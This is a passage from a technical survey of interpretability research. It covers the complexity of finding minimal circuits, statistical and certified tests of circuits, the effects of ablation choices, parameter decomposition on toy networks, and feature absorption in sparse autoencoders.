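| Smallest: no adequate circuit has fewer nodes | 1 | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ shows why local minimality is weak. Removing any one node changes the output, but removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't, because their effects cancel.

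This network happens to have only one smallest circuit. If we add two more nodes that compute x₂ and cancel each other, the output stays the same, but the network now has three smallest circuits, each with one node.

The smallest circuit, v₁ alone, fails the any-combination test, because keeping v₂ as well and removing the rest changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂. Only sets that contain all of v₁ to v₅ pass. This network therefore has a single minimal circuit under the test, with five nodes instead of one. To pass the test, a circuit needs all the parts that cancel each other, but only one of the parts that can replace each other.

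Even if everyone agrees on the circuit, its interpretation may remain open. Consider a network with two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which answers "yes" if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than ½. We can read h₁ as "at least one input is on" and h₂ as "both are on", so that the answer is "one but not both". Or we can read h₁ as a count and h₂ as the carry digit in binary addition. If we copy either neuron's value from one input to another, both readings still predict the answer.

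Starting from the algorithm instead doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose a later layer passes h₂ on unchanged. Then the step "both are on" could be in either layer, and changing the value in either one has the same effect on the answer.

### The complexity of finding small circuits

Larger networks have too many possible circuits to list. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, for example, have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could find circuits without listing them all. They studied MLPs with individual neurons as parts, and their results apply to networks of any size.

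Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one given input. We can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. If the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because there are too many inputs to try.

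Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks, and even when an approximate answer is enough. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or guarantee getting arbitrarily close to its size in percentage terms.

Finding a subset-minimal circuit of at most *u* neurons is also NP-complete for a single input. Without the size limit, the problem's complexity is unknown. Adolfi and colleagues also show that counting circuits is intractable in general, whether or not they must be subset-minimal. So researchers can't expect an efficient general method for counting the equally good explanations they have missed.

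Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find, at least for one input. The method is to put the parts in any order and remove them from the front. The network works with no parts removed and fails with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more part breaks it. A binary search finds such a point in about eight tests for 144 parts. However, only one known part of the resulting circuit is guaranteed to be essential, and a hundred others may be useless.

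| Search over 144 parts | Tests needed at most | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 8 | one part is essential |
| Try removing each part once | 144 | a quasi-minimal circuit appears along the way |
| Repeat until nothing more can go | 10,440 | every part is essential, taken singly |
| Try every subset | about 2 × 10⁴³ | the smallest circuit |

Popular methods for automated circuit discovery remove parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if its effect is small. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these methods are therefore suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts.

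The any-combination test is hard too. Given a set of supposedly unused neurons, deciding whether the output on one input stays the same whichever of them are removed is coNP-complete, so a harmful combination is easy to check once found but may be hard to find. But the running time grows exponentially only with the size of the set being tested. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, which a computer can try one by one.

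All of these are worst-case results, so trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Some of those experiments come from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, who tested six published circuits, with edges as the parts. Two belong to transformers that researchers compiled from short programs, so the right circuit is known. The other four came from trained models, and researchers had found them by hand. The tests use samples of inputs for each task, and each has a precise pass mark:

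- *Equivalence*: the circuit should outperform the full model on about half the inputs, or more exactly on 40–60% of them.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score should be statistically independent of the original model's score.
- *Minimality*: removing an edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would.

To get examples of irrelevant edges for the last test, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from these paths. An edge in the original circuit fails the test if its effect isn't reliably larger than that of 90% of these random edges.

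| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Computing a proportion | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |
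| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half the edges in the circuit for choosing a later year, with little effect on faithfulness. The two circuits are still far from arbitrary, since both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes the first two tests if the data show no clear deviation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real one. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it can't rule out that a group of edges is unnecessary. For example, the circuit for Python documentation passed, but Shi and colleagues could remove a few of its edges without loss. The random edges used for comparison had almost no effect, so the circuit's edges needed only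 a tiny effect to pass.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

As Shi and colleagues removed edges from the indirect-object circuit, its faithfulness rose and fell rather than declining steadily, partly because some heads make the right answer less likely. When this happens, a search that removes parts one at a time can get stuck. In the network of six nodes, the search removes v₆ and then stops at five nodes, whatever order it uses, although v₁ alone would suffice.

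Hadad and colleagues identify a condition that prevents this. A standard for circuits is *monotonic* if adding parts to a circuit that meets it never makes the circuit fail. With a monotonic standard, trying to remove each part once always leads to a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained an unnecessary part *p*, so that some smaller circuit within it met the standard without *p*. When the search tried to remove *p*, the remaining parts included that smaller circuit. By monotonicity they met the standard too, so the search would have removed *p*.

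Ordinary faithfulness isn't monotonic, since v₁ gives the right output but v₁ and v₂ together don't. The any-combination test is monotonic by definition, because if every set containing a circuit works, so does every set containing a larger version of it. A one-pass search would therefore give a subset-minimal circuit if researchers could run the full test at every step.

Hadad and colleagues use a different monotonic standard. The circuit's output must stay within a set distance of the network's for every small change to the given inputs, and for any values the removed parts could take over a range of inputs at least as wide. They check this with a neural network verifier, which is software that proves limits on a network's output for a whole continuous range of inputs, whereas ordinary tests only try samples.

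The proof of monotonicity also relies on the assumption that the parts can take any combination of the values each can take on its own. Two neurons that always have the same value violate this, because one can't be on while the other is off. Related neurons in trained networks may often be correlated in this way.

Monotonicity also helps find the smallest circuit. A set of parts is a *blocking set* if removing it from the network breaks the behaviour. Under monotonicity, every adequate circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set. In the first section's example, a behaviour can run through head 1 alone or through heads 2 and 3 together. The smallest blocking sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Both {1} and {2, 3} include a part from each, and {1} is smaller, so it is the smallest circuit.

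A search can set a lower limit on the size of any adequate circuit without finding every blocking set. It looks for the smallest set of parts that includes at least one from each blocking set found so far, and no adequate circuit can have fewer parts than that. If those parts form an adequate circuit, it must be a smallest one. Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three parts. For 100 parts, this takes 166,750 tests, compared with about 10³⁰ for all subsets. In some runs, the circuit found by the one-pass search was already as small as the lower limit, which proves that no smaller circuit met the standard.

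The experiments used small image classifiers. The parts were neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the other datasets. One experiment compared an ordinary search, which checks the circuit on sampled images, with one that certifies the circuit for all small changes to those images. Both searches set removed parts to zero.

| Images | Average size, ordinary search | Average size, certified search | Ordinary circuits that held up under small changes |
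|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The ordinary circuits were smaller on average, but most of them failed after small changes to the images. They were smaller partly because the ordinary search checked too few inputs. The certified search took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary one took less than half a second.

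The certified circuits in this comparison are provably robust but not provably minimal, because the standard covers only one way of replacing the removed parts. Proving minimality requires meeting both requirements, and the proof holds only near the chosen images. Current verifiers also can't handle the largest models, so nobody has comparable guarantees for a large language model.

### How the type of ablation changes the circuit

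To run a circuit on its own, researchers must set the outputs of the removed parts to some value. Wang and colleagues decided against zero because later parts may rely on a head's usual output and because the results were noisy. They instead used each head's average output over sentences with three different names. An average over the original sentences would have kept information they all share, such as the fact that one name is repeated, so the heads that detect the repetition might have seemed unnecessary.

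A small example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a network's output is P + Q + R + |S|. On the task's sentences, P is always 2 and Q is always 1. R and S are independent, and each is +1 or −1 equally often. On sentences with three different names, Q is 0 and everything else is the same. The circuit must match the network's output exactly on every task sentence.

| Value given to removed parts | Smallest circuit |
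|---|---|
| Zero | P, Q, R, S |
| Average over sentences with three names | Q, R, S |
| Average over task sentences | R, S |
| Value from a random sentence with three names | Q, R |
| Value from a random task sentence | R |

The network is the same in every row, but its smallest circuit has anywhere from one to four parts. P is necessary only under zero ablation, because its value never changes. Q is necessary unless the replacement comes from sentences where a name is repeated. S is necessary under averaging because its average is 0, while |S| is 1 for every real sentence. Replacing S with its value from another sentence keeps |S| at 1, so S is unnecessary in that case.

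Each type of ablation tests something different, so none of these circuits is wrong. Zero ablation tests whether the network needs a part's output at all, while resampling tests whether it needs the information that distinguishes this input from the others. Calling a circuit minimal therefore has no definite meaning until researchers specify what values replace the outputs of the ablated parts.

Test results for published circuits also depend on what replaces the removed signals. In tests on GPT-2 Small, Shi and colleagues replaced them with their values on a slightly altered sentence. Removing the whole model then did less damage than removing only the indirect-object circuit. This may be because replacing every signal amounts to running the model normally on the altered sentence, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two sentences. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.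 Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

Hadad and colleagues also searched for circuits using zeros and averages as replacement values. Depending on the dataset, only 33–63% of these circuits still worked for every replacement value in a continuous range. Covering the whole range didn't always require larger circuits. For handwritten digits, the certified circuits had 17.0 neurons on average, compared with 20.0 under zero ablation. This may be because zero is further from a neuron's normal values than anything in the certified range, and so harder to tolerate than the whole range.

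### Whether the circuit has to be unique

According to Adolfi and colleagues, a *sufficient* circuit, which produces the behaviour by itself, is enough to predict the output. Disabling the behaviour reliably requires a *necessary* circuit, which they define as a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. In the example where A or B is enough, {A} and {B} are both sufficient, but only {A, B} is necessary. Necessary circuits are also intractable to find in general.

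Either of the two smallest circuits is enough to predict the output. But someone trying to remove a dangerous ability from a model needs to find both, because disabling one would leave the other working. An explanation of how the network computes its output should also mention both A and B, and say whether B is always active or becomes active only when A fails. A smallest circuit can't show this because it includes only one of the two.

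## Parameter decomposition tested on toy networks with known mechanisms

Nobody has a list of a large network's true mechanisms to check a decomposition against, so the first tests use toy networks. Their tasks are simple enough that researchers can write down the expected mechanisms in advance. Braun and colleagues tested APD, the first parameter decomposition method, on three toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* repeated these tests with SPD, APD's successor, and added harder ones.

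### Five features in two dimensions

The first test uses the network of Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. It learns to reproduce its own input x by computing

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b),$$

where W has two rows and five columns. The expected answer is the split by feature from the first section, with five components that each contain one column of W and zeros everywhere else.

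For each column of W, Braun and colleagues found the component whose corresponding column was closest to it in direction. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two columns and the ratio of their lengths, both of which equal 1 for a perfect match. They repeated this for a network with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

| Network | APD: cosine | APD: length | SPD: cosine | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
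| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

A cosine of 0.998 is an angle of about 3.6 degrees, so APD's columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions, but they were 6–11% too short. The components still added up to W, so the missing part of each column must have ended up in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty on rank conflicted with the goal of matching the output. SPD has no such penalty, and its columns had nearly the right length.

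The undivided matrix W would score exactly 1 on both of these measures, because each of its columns matches itself, so a high score doesn't show that APD separated the features. The evidence for that comes from plots of APD's components, which show one main column in each. SPD can't get a high score by leaving W whole. Its subcomponents are rank-one matrices, whose columns are all parallel, so one subcomponent can't match two columns that point in different directions. In the five-feature network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available, used five, and left the rest close to zero.

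APD was also fragile and needed more tuning than SPD. It worked on the five-feature network only after Braun and colleagues computed the attributions from the decomposed weights instead of the original ones, a change that didn't help elsewhere. They blame the strong interference between five features in such a small space.

The extra identity matrix I sits between W and Wᵀ, so the network computes ReLU(WᵀIWx + b) and its output doesn't change. The matrix makes the test harder because splitting it incorrectly can lower the number of active parts, as in the earlier pentagon example, where a made-up decomposition split such a matrix into one part per arrow plus a leftover. The expected decomposition has five parts for W and two for I, with both parts of I needed on almost every input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that SPD found these seven parts. The two parts of I are meaningful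 only as a sum, since many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to I.

### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

The second toy network has 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time and the others between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, it should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix E assigns each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this space and adds its result back, and Eᵀ maps the sum to the outputs. The direct path around the neurons supplies xᵢ, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

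With one neuron per function, the network could compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly but would have to ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this approach would give and used several neurons for each input, so it seemed to compute all 100. Braun and colleagues therefore expected APD to find one component per input. They gave it 130 components, because some stop being used during training, and it found one for each input. Each component used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that input.

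To check that the components were independent, Braun and colleagues removed a random half of them. The output usually changed only slightly if they kept the components for the inputs that were present. When they removed those components too, the error rose sharply. But the errors formed two clusters in both cases, because some components also contained part of a second function. Removing one of these components increased the error whenever the second function's input was present.

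The third network splits the 50 neurons between two successive layers, 25 in each. APD found components that spanned both layers. Most again corresponded to a single input, though more components mixed two functions than before.

Some of these flaws came from APD's sensitivity to k, which sets how many components it keeps. If k is larger than the number of inputs present, APD has to switch on extra components and spreads a function over several of them.

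SPD, which learns how many parts each input needs, split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per input. These parts didn't mix functions, and they matched the original weights more closely than APD's did. SPD split the matrix leading out of the neurons into 50 rank-one pieces. Many of these were active even when only one input was present, so the paper counts all 50 as a single component of rank 50. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 parts, one per input.

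The SPD researchers at first thought either answer was possible, but they now think APD gave the wrong one because k was badly chosen. There is good reason to agree, since the 100 inputs produce 100 patterns of activity in only 50 neurons, just as five features pass through the two dimensions of the identity matrix. A part made for one pattern would therefore also respond to many of the others.

SPD gave similar results when the neurons were spread over two layers. It also worked on a network with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers, which was too hard for APD. The results for these deeper networks depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the parts' contributions were slightly too large, and the researchers don't know why.

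A reader of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) objected that the method is much more limited than it seems. Because the parts must add up to the matrix, the reader argued, SPD has to return the whole linear map whenever the features outnumber the larger of the matrix's two dimensions. A ReLU directly after the matrix might prevent this by filtering out the effects of the other parts. The toy networks can't test the objection, because none has a matrix with more expected parts than its larger dimension. W has five parts and five columns, and the matrix leading into the 50 neurons has 100 parts but 1,000 input dimensions.

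### Splitting under too much pressure

SPD's result also depends on how strongly it penalises importance. In the network with 50 neurons, a weak penalty left several parts of the first matrix active for a single input. A strong penalty pushed the importances well below 1, increased the output error, and broke the rank-50 component into roughly one part per input. This looked like feature splitting, in which a method divides a real unit into ever narrower ones, although the any-combination ablation test should prevent that.

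Bushnaq and colleagues later attributed the splitting to a "math bug". Importances are supposed to lie between 0 and 1. A sharp cutoff gives gradient descent no slope outside this range, so SPD used a "leaky" version that let some values fall slightly below 0. A negative importance allows a negative mask, which subtracts the part from the weights instead of removing it.

A simple calculation suggests why this would weaken the test. With an importance of 0, random masks average ½, so the made-up, supposedly unused parts still add a systematic error. If the importance were as low as −1, the masks would average 0 and the systematic error would disappear, leaving only noise. In their later paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report seeing no feature splitting when they gave SPD or VPD more subcomponents, including on toy networks with known answers.

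### Does the network really compute 100 functions?

Braun and colleagues called the 50-neuron network's behaviour "compressed computation" because they weren't sure it was computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by relying on few inputs being present at once. In 2025, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* argued that it was not, and Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) developed the argument in a paper of the same title.

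The problem is the random matrix E. Its 100 directions are only approximately perpendicular, so reading the inputs back with Eᵀ mixes them slightly. If we write EᵀE = I − M, the direct path supplies x − Mx instead of x. To reach the target x + ReLU(x), the neurons therefore have to produce

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx.$$

The entries of M are small, typically about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, but each input has 99 of them.

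If the network ignores one function, its average squared error on that function, when the input is present, is

$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac16.$$

A network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 therefore has an average error of 1/12 ≈ 0.083. The trained network's error was about 0.06, which had looked like evidence that it computed more than 50 functions.

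Bhagat and colleagues trained the same neurons on ReLU(x) + Mx directly, which let them vary M. Without M, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. With M, the error fell as the entries of M grew, until their typical size reached about 0.03. Braun and colleagues had thought the mixing might only help the network learn, so Bhagat and colleagues also continued training a network without M after first training it with M. The error immediately returned to about 0.083.

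The additional task probably lowers the error because, in some directions, Mx partly cancels the x/2 term in ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. This leaves less for the neurons to reproduce, so ignoring those directions adds little error. The trained neurons did concentrate on the roughly 50 directions in which M is positive. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from M alone that beat the 0.083 baseline, but these didn't match the trained network, whose mechanism is still not fully understood.

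This undermines the claim that APD and SPD recovered known mechanisms in this network. Each input has its own pattern of neurons, so splitting the first matrix into 100 parts may still be correct. But the network doesn't compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and nobody has fully explained what it does instead, so there is no known mechanism to compare the parts with. The deeper networks use the same kind of random embedding and the same target, so the doubt probably applies to them too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that comparing a network's loss with a baseline isn't enough without also checking the mechanism.

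Two changes to the training produce a network that probably does compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removes the direct path and penalises the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one function and none on another, or an error of 0.71 on both. The squared errors add up to about 1 in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second. The new penalty therefore favours approximating every function over computing half of them perfectly.

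The resulting network handled all 100 functions about equally well. By the new measure, computing only 50 of the functions gave a loss about 28 times as high as this network's. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these combinations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activity onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. They also designed such combinations by hand and set all the weights from them using three numbers. The best of these hand-designed networks had a loss 12% higher than the trained network's.

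### Small transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to attention layers. An attention head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value matrix determines what it copies. Whether a part matters can depend on other positions in the text, so Christensen and Smith gave the networks that predict importance the whole sequence as input.

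Their toy transformer has two layers with one attention head each. It reads 64 tokens, including a special marker that appears once at a random position and again at the end, and must predict the token that followed the first marker. This requires the two-step circuit for repeated sequences described in the first section. The token after the first marker attends back to that marker, and the final marker then attends to that token.

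SPD found this circuit, using one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. These were active mostly at the positions where the circuit uses them. The second value matrix had 11 subcomponents, with about five active at a time, presumably because the head has to copy any of 128 tokens. A method that removed the smallest singular values from each matrix had to keep more parts to match the original outputs equally well. Christensen and Smith also confirmed that the first step relies on position. When they removed the positional information from the query, attention to the first marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

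The low output error that Christensen and Smith report is weaker evidence. They measured it with masks equal to the importances and also used such masks in training. Bushnaq and colleagues consider good reconstruction trivial under those conditions. The decomposed model's attention patterns also differed noticeably from the original's in the first layer, though hardly at all in the second. This may be harmless, since only the prediction at the last position counted in training. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

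Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, which state that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. With so little data, most of the model is unused, so SPD can write a new mechanism into the spare parts instead of finding the original one. For example, a few parts in the last layer could simply output "golf". To make this harder, they replaced only a random selection of layers at each training step and left the others unchanged. A new mechanism is then missing whenever its layer isn't replaced, and it may clash with the original layers.

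The result had 96 active subcomponents, making it about 99% smaller than the full model. Three of them, in the first MLP layer, were each active for only one of the sentences, at "obe", "Bryant" and "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on 100 other facts. For Bryant, suppressing a direction at both names had the largest effect. With the golf direction suppressed, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer.

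These edits show that the directions matter in GPT-2 itself, but not that the other 93 parts are correct or that the same parts would appear with more data. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody had tested an SPD decomposition against ablations chosen to break it.

### How much of the success is built in

Braun and colleagues chose the columns of W as the true mechanisms because they add up to W, they are simple, and only a few are needed on any input. APD's training rewards the same three properties, so finding the columns shows that the optimiser works. This is useful to know because APD failed when the network contained an extra identity matrix. But it doesn't show that parts with these properties are the network's mechanisms. Someone who thought the two neurons were the real parts would expect the two rows of W, and would conclude that both methods had failed.

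The expected answer for the network with 50 neurons differed between papers. Braun and colleagues reported that APD had recovered the true mechanisms, with the second matrix split into 100 parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also reported recovering the true mechanisms, but with that matrix as a single part. At least one of these must be wrong, and neither paper had an independent answer to compare with. The researchers also grouped SPD's rank-one pieces based on the mechanisms they expected.

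A fairer test needs mechanisms that researchers have established some other way. The toy transformer comes closer to this, because its task requires two steps and SPD could have returned parts that didn't match them. Braun and colleagues also tried APD on a network whose weights they had set by hand. They knew what they intended the weights to do, although the same weights may allow other descriptions.

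The network trained on fourth powers may be the best candidate so far. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out its mechanism without parameter decomposition, and they plan to test APD and SPD on it. Their account specifies which neurons each part of the first matrix should use, but it is less clear about how the second matrix should be divided. The second matrix reads each function mainly from that function's own neurons, but it is also close to a single inverse of the whole first matrix. Researchers would still have to decide in advance whether to expect 100 parts in the second matrix or one.

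## Sparse dictionaries tested where the right answer is known

Researchers can test whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features that are already known. These can be features the researchers chose and used to generate synthetic activations, or features that a language model must have, such as the first letter of a word.

When an SAE misses a known feature, such tests can also show why. Researchers can set an SAE's latents to the true features by hand and compare its loss with that of a trained SAE. If the hand-set SAE has a higher loss, the objective is at fault because the true code doesn't minimize it, and if it has a lower loss, training failed to find the better solution. The architecture is at fault when the SAE can't express the true code, for instance because it has fewer latents than there are features.

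### How "short" absorbs "starts with S"

Suppose a model represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, f₁ for "starts with S" and f₂ for the word itself. An SAE with one latent per feature needs two active latents for "short".

It can use just one active latent. The latent for "short" also includes the "starts with S" direction, so it writes f₁ + f₂, and the general latent stays off whenever the word is "short". The reconstruction is still exact. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect *absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. The general latent still seems to mean "starts with S", but it fails to activate on some S words for no obvious reason.

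Chanin and colleagues also proved that the usual sparsity penalty favours absorption. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general latent reads along f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁, while the specific latent reads along f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁. On "short", the two latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

This is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the two values falls from 2 to 1 as δ grows. If both features occur together with probability p₁₁ and the general one occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the average penalty is proportional to

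$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

In one synthetic dataset, the general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Full absorption lowers both the average sum of latent activations and the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. Many SAEs keep every decoder direction at length 1, so the specific latent needs a value of √2 ≈ 1.41 when both features are present, which is still less than the total of 2 for two separate latents. The wrong code therefore has a lower training loss, and better training would only make the SAE reach it more reliably.

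The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on this dataset absorbed the general feature. When the same features occurred independently, it recovered all of them. Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent usually still fired alongside the specific one, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features.

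### First letters in language models

The first letter of a word is a convenient test for real models because anyone can check the answer and researchers can show that the models know it. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a few examples of words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations. They compared these probes with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for this model, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

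None of the SAEs matched the probes. One SAE in layer 3 had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of relevant cases in which it activates), and a perfect score is 1. The "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short", but a latent for that specific word did. Although the "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the probe's direction, it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

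Ablation confirmed that the model was using this contribution. Removing the "short" latent damaged the spelling answer far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing that latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model did use "starts with S" on this word, even though the latent that seemed to represent it was off.

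To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues took the words that a probe classified correctly and counted those where every first-letter latent was off and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest ablation effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb the feature. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the letter information to another position.

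### Remedies for absorption

The best-known remedy, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), is to train several nested dictionaries at once. Each dictionary includes all the latents of the smaller ones and must reconstruct the input by itself. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for the word "short", its error increases when the "starts with S" latent stays off at "short".

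On synthetic data with a hierarchy of features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly, while a standard SAE absorbed them. Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

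Other methods add a penalty to the training loss. *C²R* (2026) compares several on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, again using first letters. The baseline, BatchTopK, keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs. A higher fidelity score means the model's predictions stay closer to the original ones when the reconstruction replaces its activations.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
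| BatchTopK | 19.9% | 0.960 |
| With a penalty on similar latent directions | 6.1% | 0.962 |
| With the C²R penalty | 5.9% | 0.963 |
| With twice that C²R penalty | 4.3% | 0.952 |

Both penalties removed about 70% of the measured absorption without lowering fidelity. Pushing further did lower it, and some absorption remained in every case.

Matryoshka SAEs may also replace one problem with another. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that SAEs with fewer latents than there are features merge correlated features. They do so because, when latents are scarce, reconstruction error is lower if a latent covers parts of several features. The innermost dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are small by design, so they are prone to this merging. The paper proposes a modified Matryoshka SAE.

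Sparsity can also erase the specific features instead of the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too. They represent each kind of fruit as a shared "fruit" direction plus a perpendicular part of length α that is its own. If k fruits are present and each active latent costs λ, one latent per fruit costs λk and leaves no error. A single "fruit" latent costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The single latent is at least as cheap when

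$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With α = 0.5 and three fruits, this happens when λ is at least 0.375. Zhang and colleagues report that the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 settings they simulated. But that check compares the losses of the same two codes on random samples, so it mainly confirms the algebra. When they trained SAEs, the results agreed with the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

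### Too few or too many active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE learns incorrect features when its average L0 is wrong, though researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

When L0 is too low, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing features in a single latent. Suppose that feature B is present on half the inputs that contain feature A, both at strength 1, and that the SAE may use only the latent for A. If this latent writes A alone, the squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 otherwise, or 0.5 on average. If it writes A + ½B, the error is always 0.25, but the latent no longer represents A alone.

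The SAE's learned offset can account for how common B is overall. The latent therefore includes roughly the difference A makes, which is negative for features that rarely occur with A. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom appear together.

One test of this used five synthetic features, with an average of two active at a time. An SAE with L0 = 2 learned the features perfectly. With L0 = 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct features even when it started with them, and its latents mixed correlated features, with the expected sign for positive and negative correlations. A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11.

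| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed features |
| 11 | The true features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, but others that mixed features |

At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features had 4.88. The true code has about 11 active latents, more than this limit allows, so a wrong dictionary scores better on the objective. Researchers who choose the SAE with the lowest error at a given sparsity would therefore reject the one with the true features.

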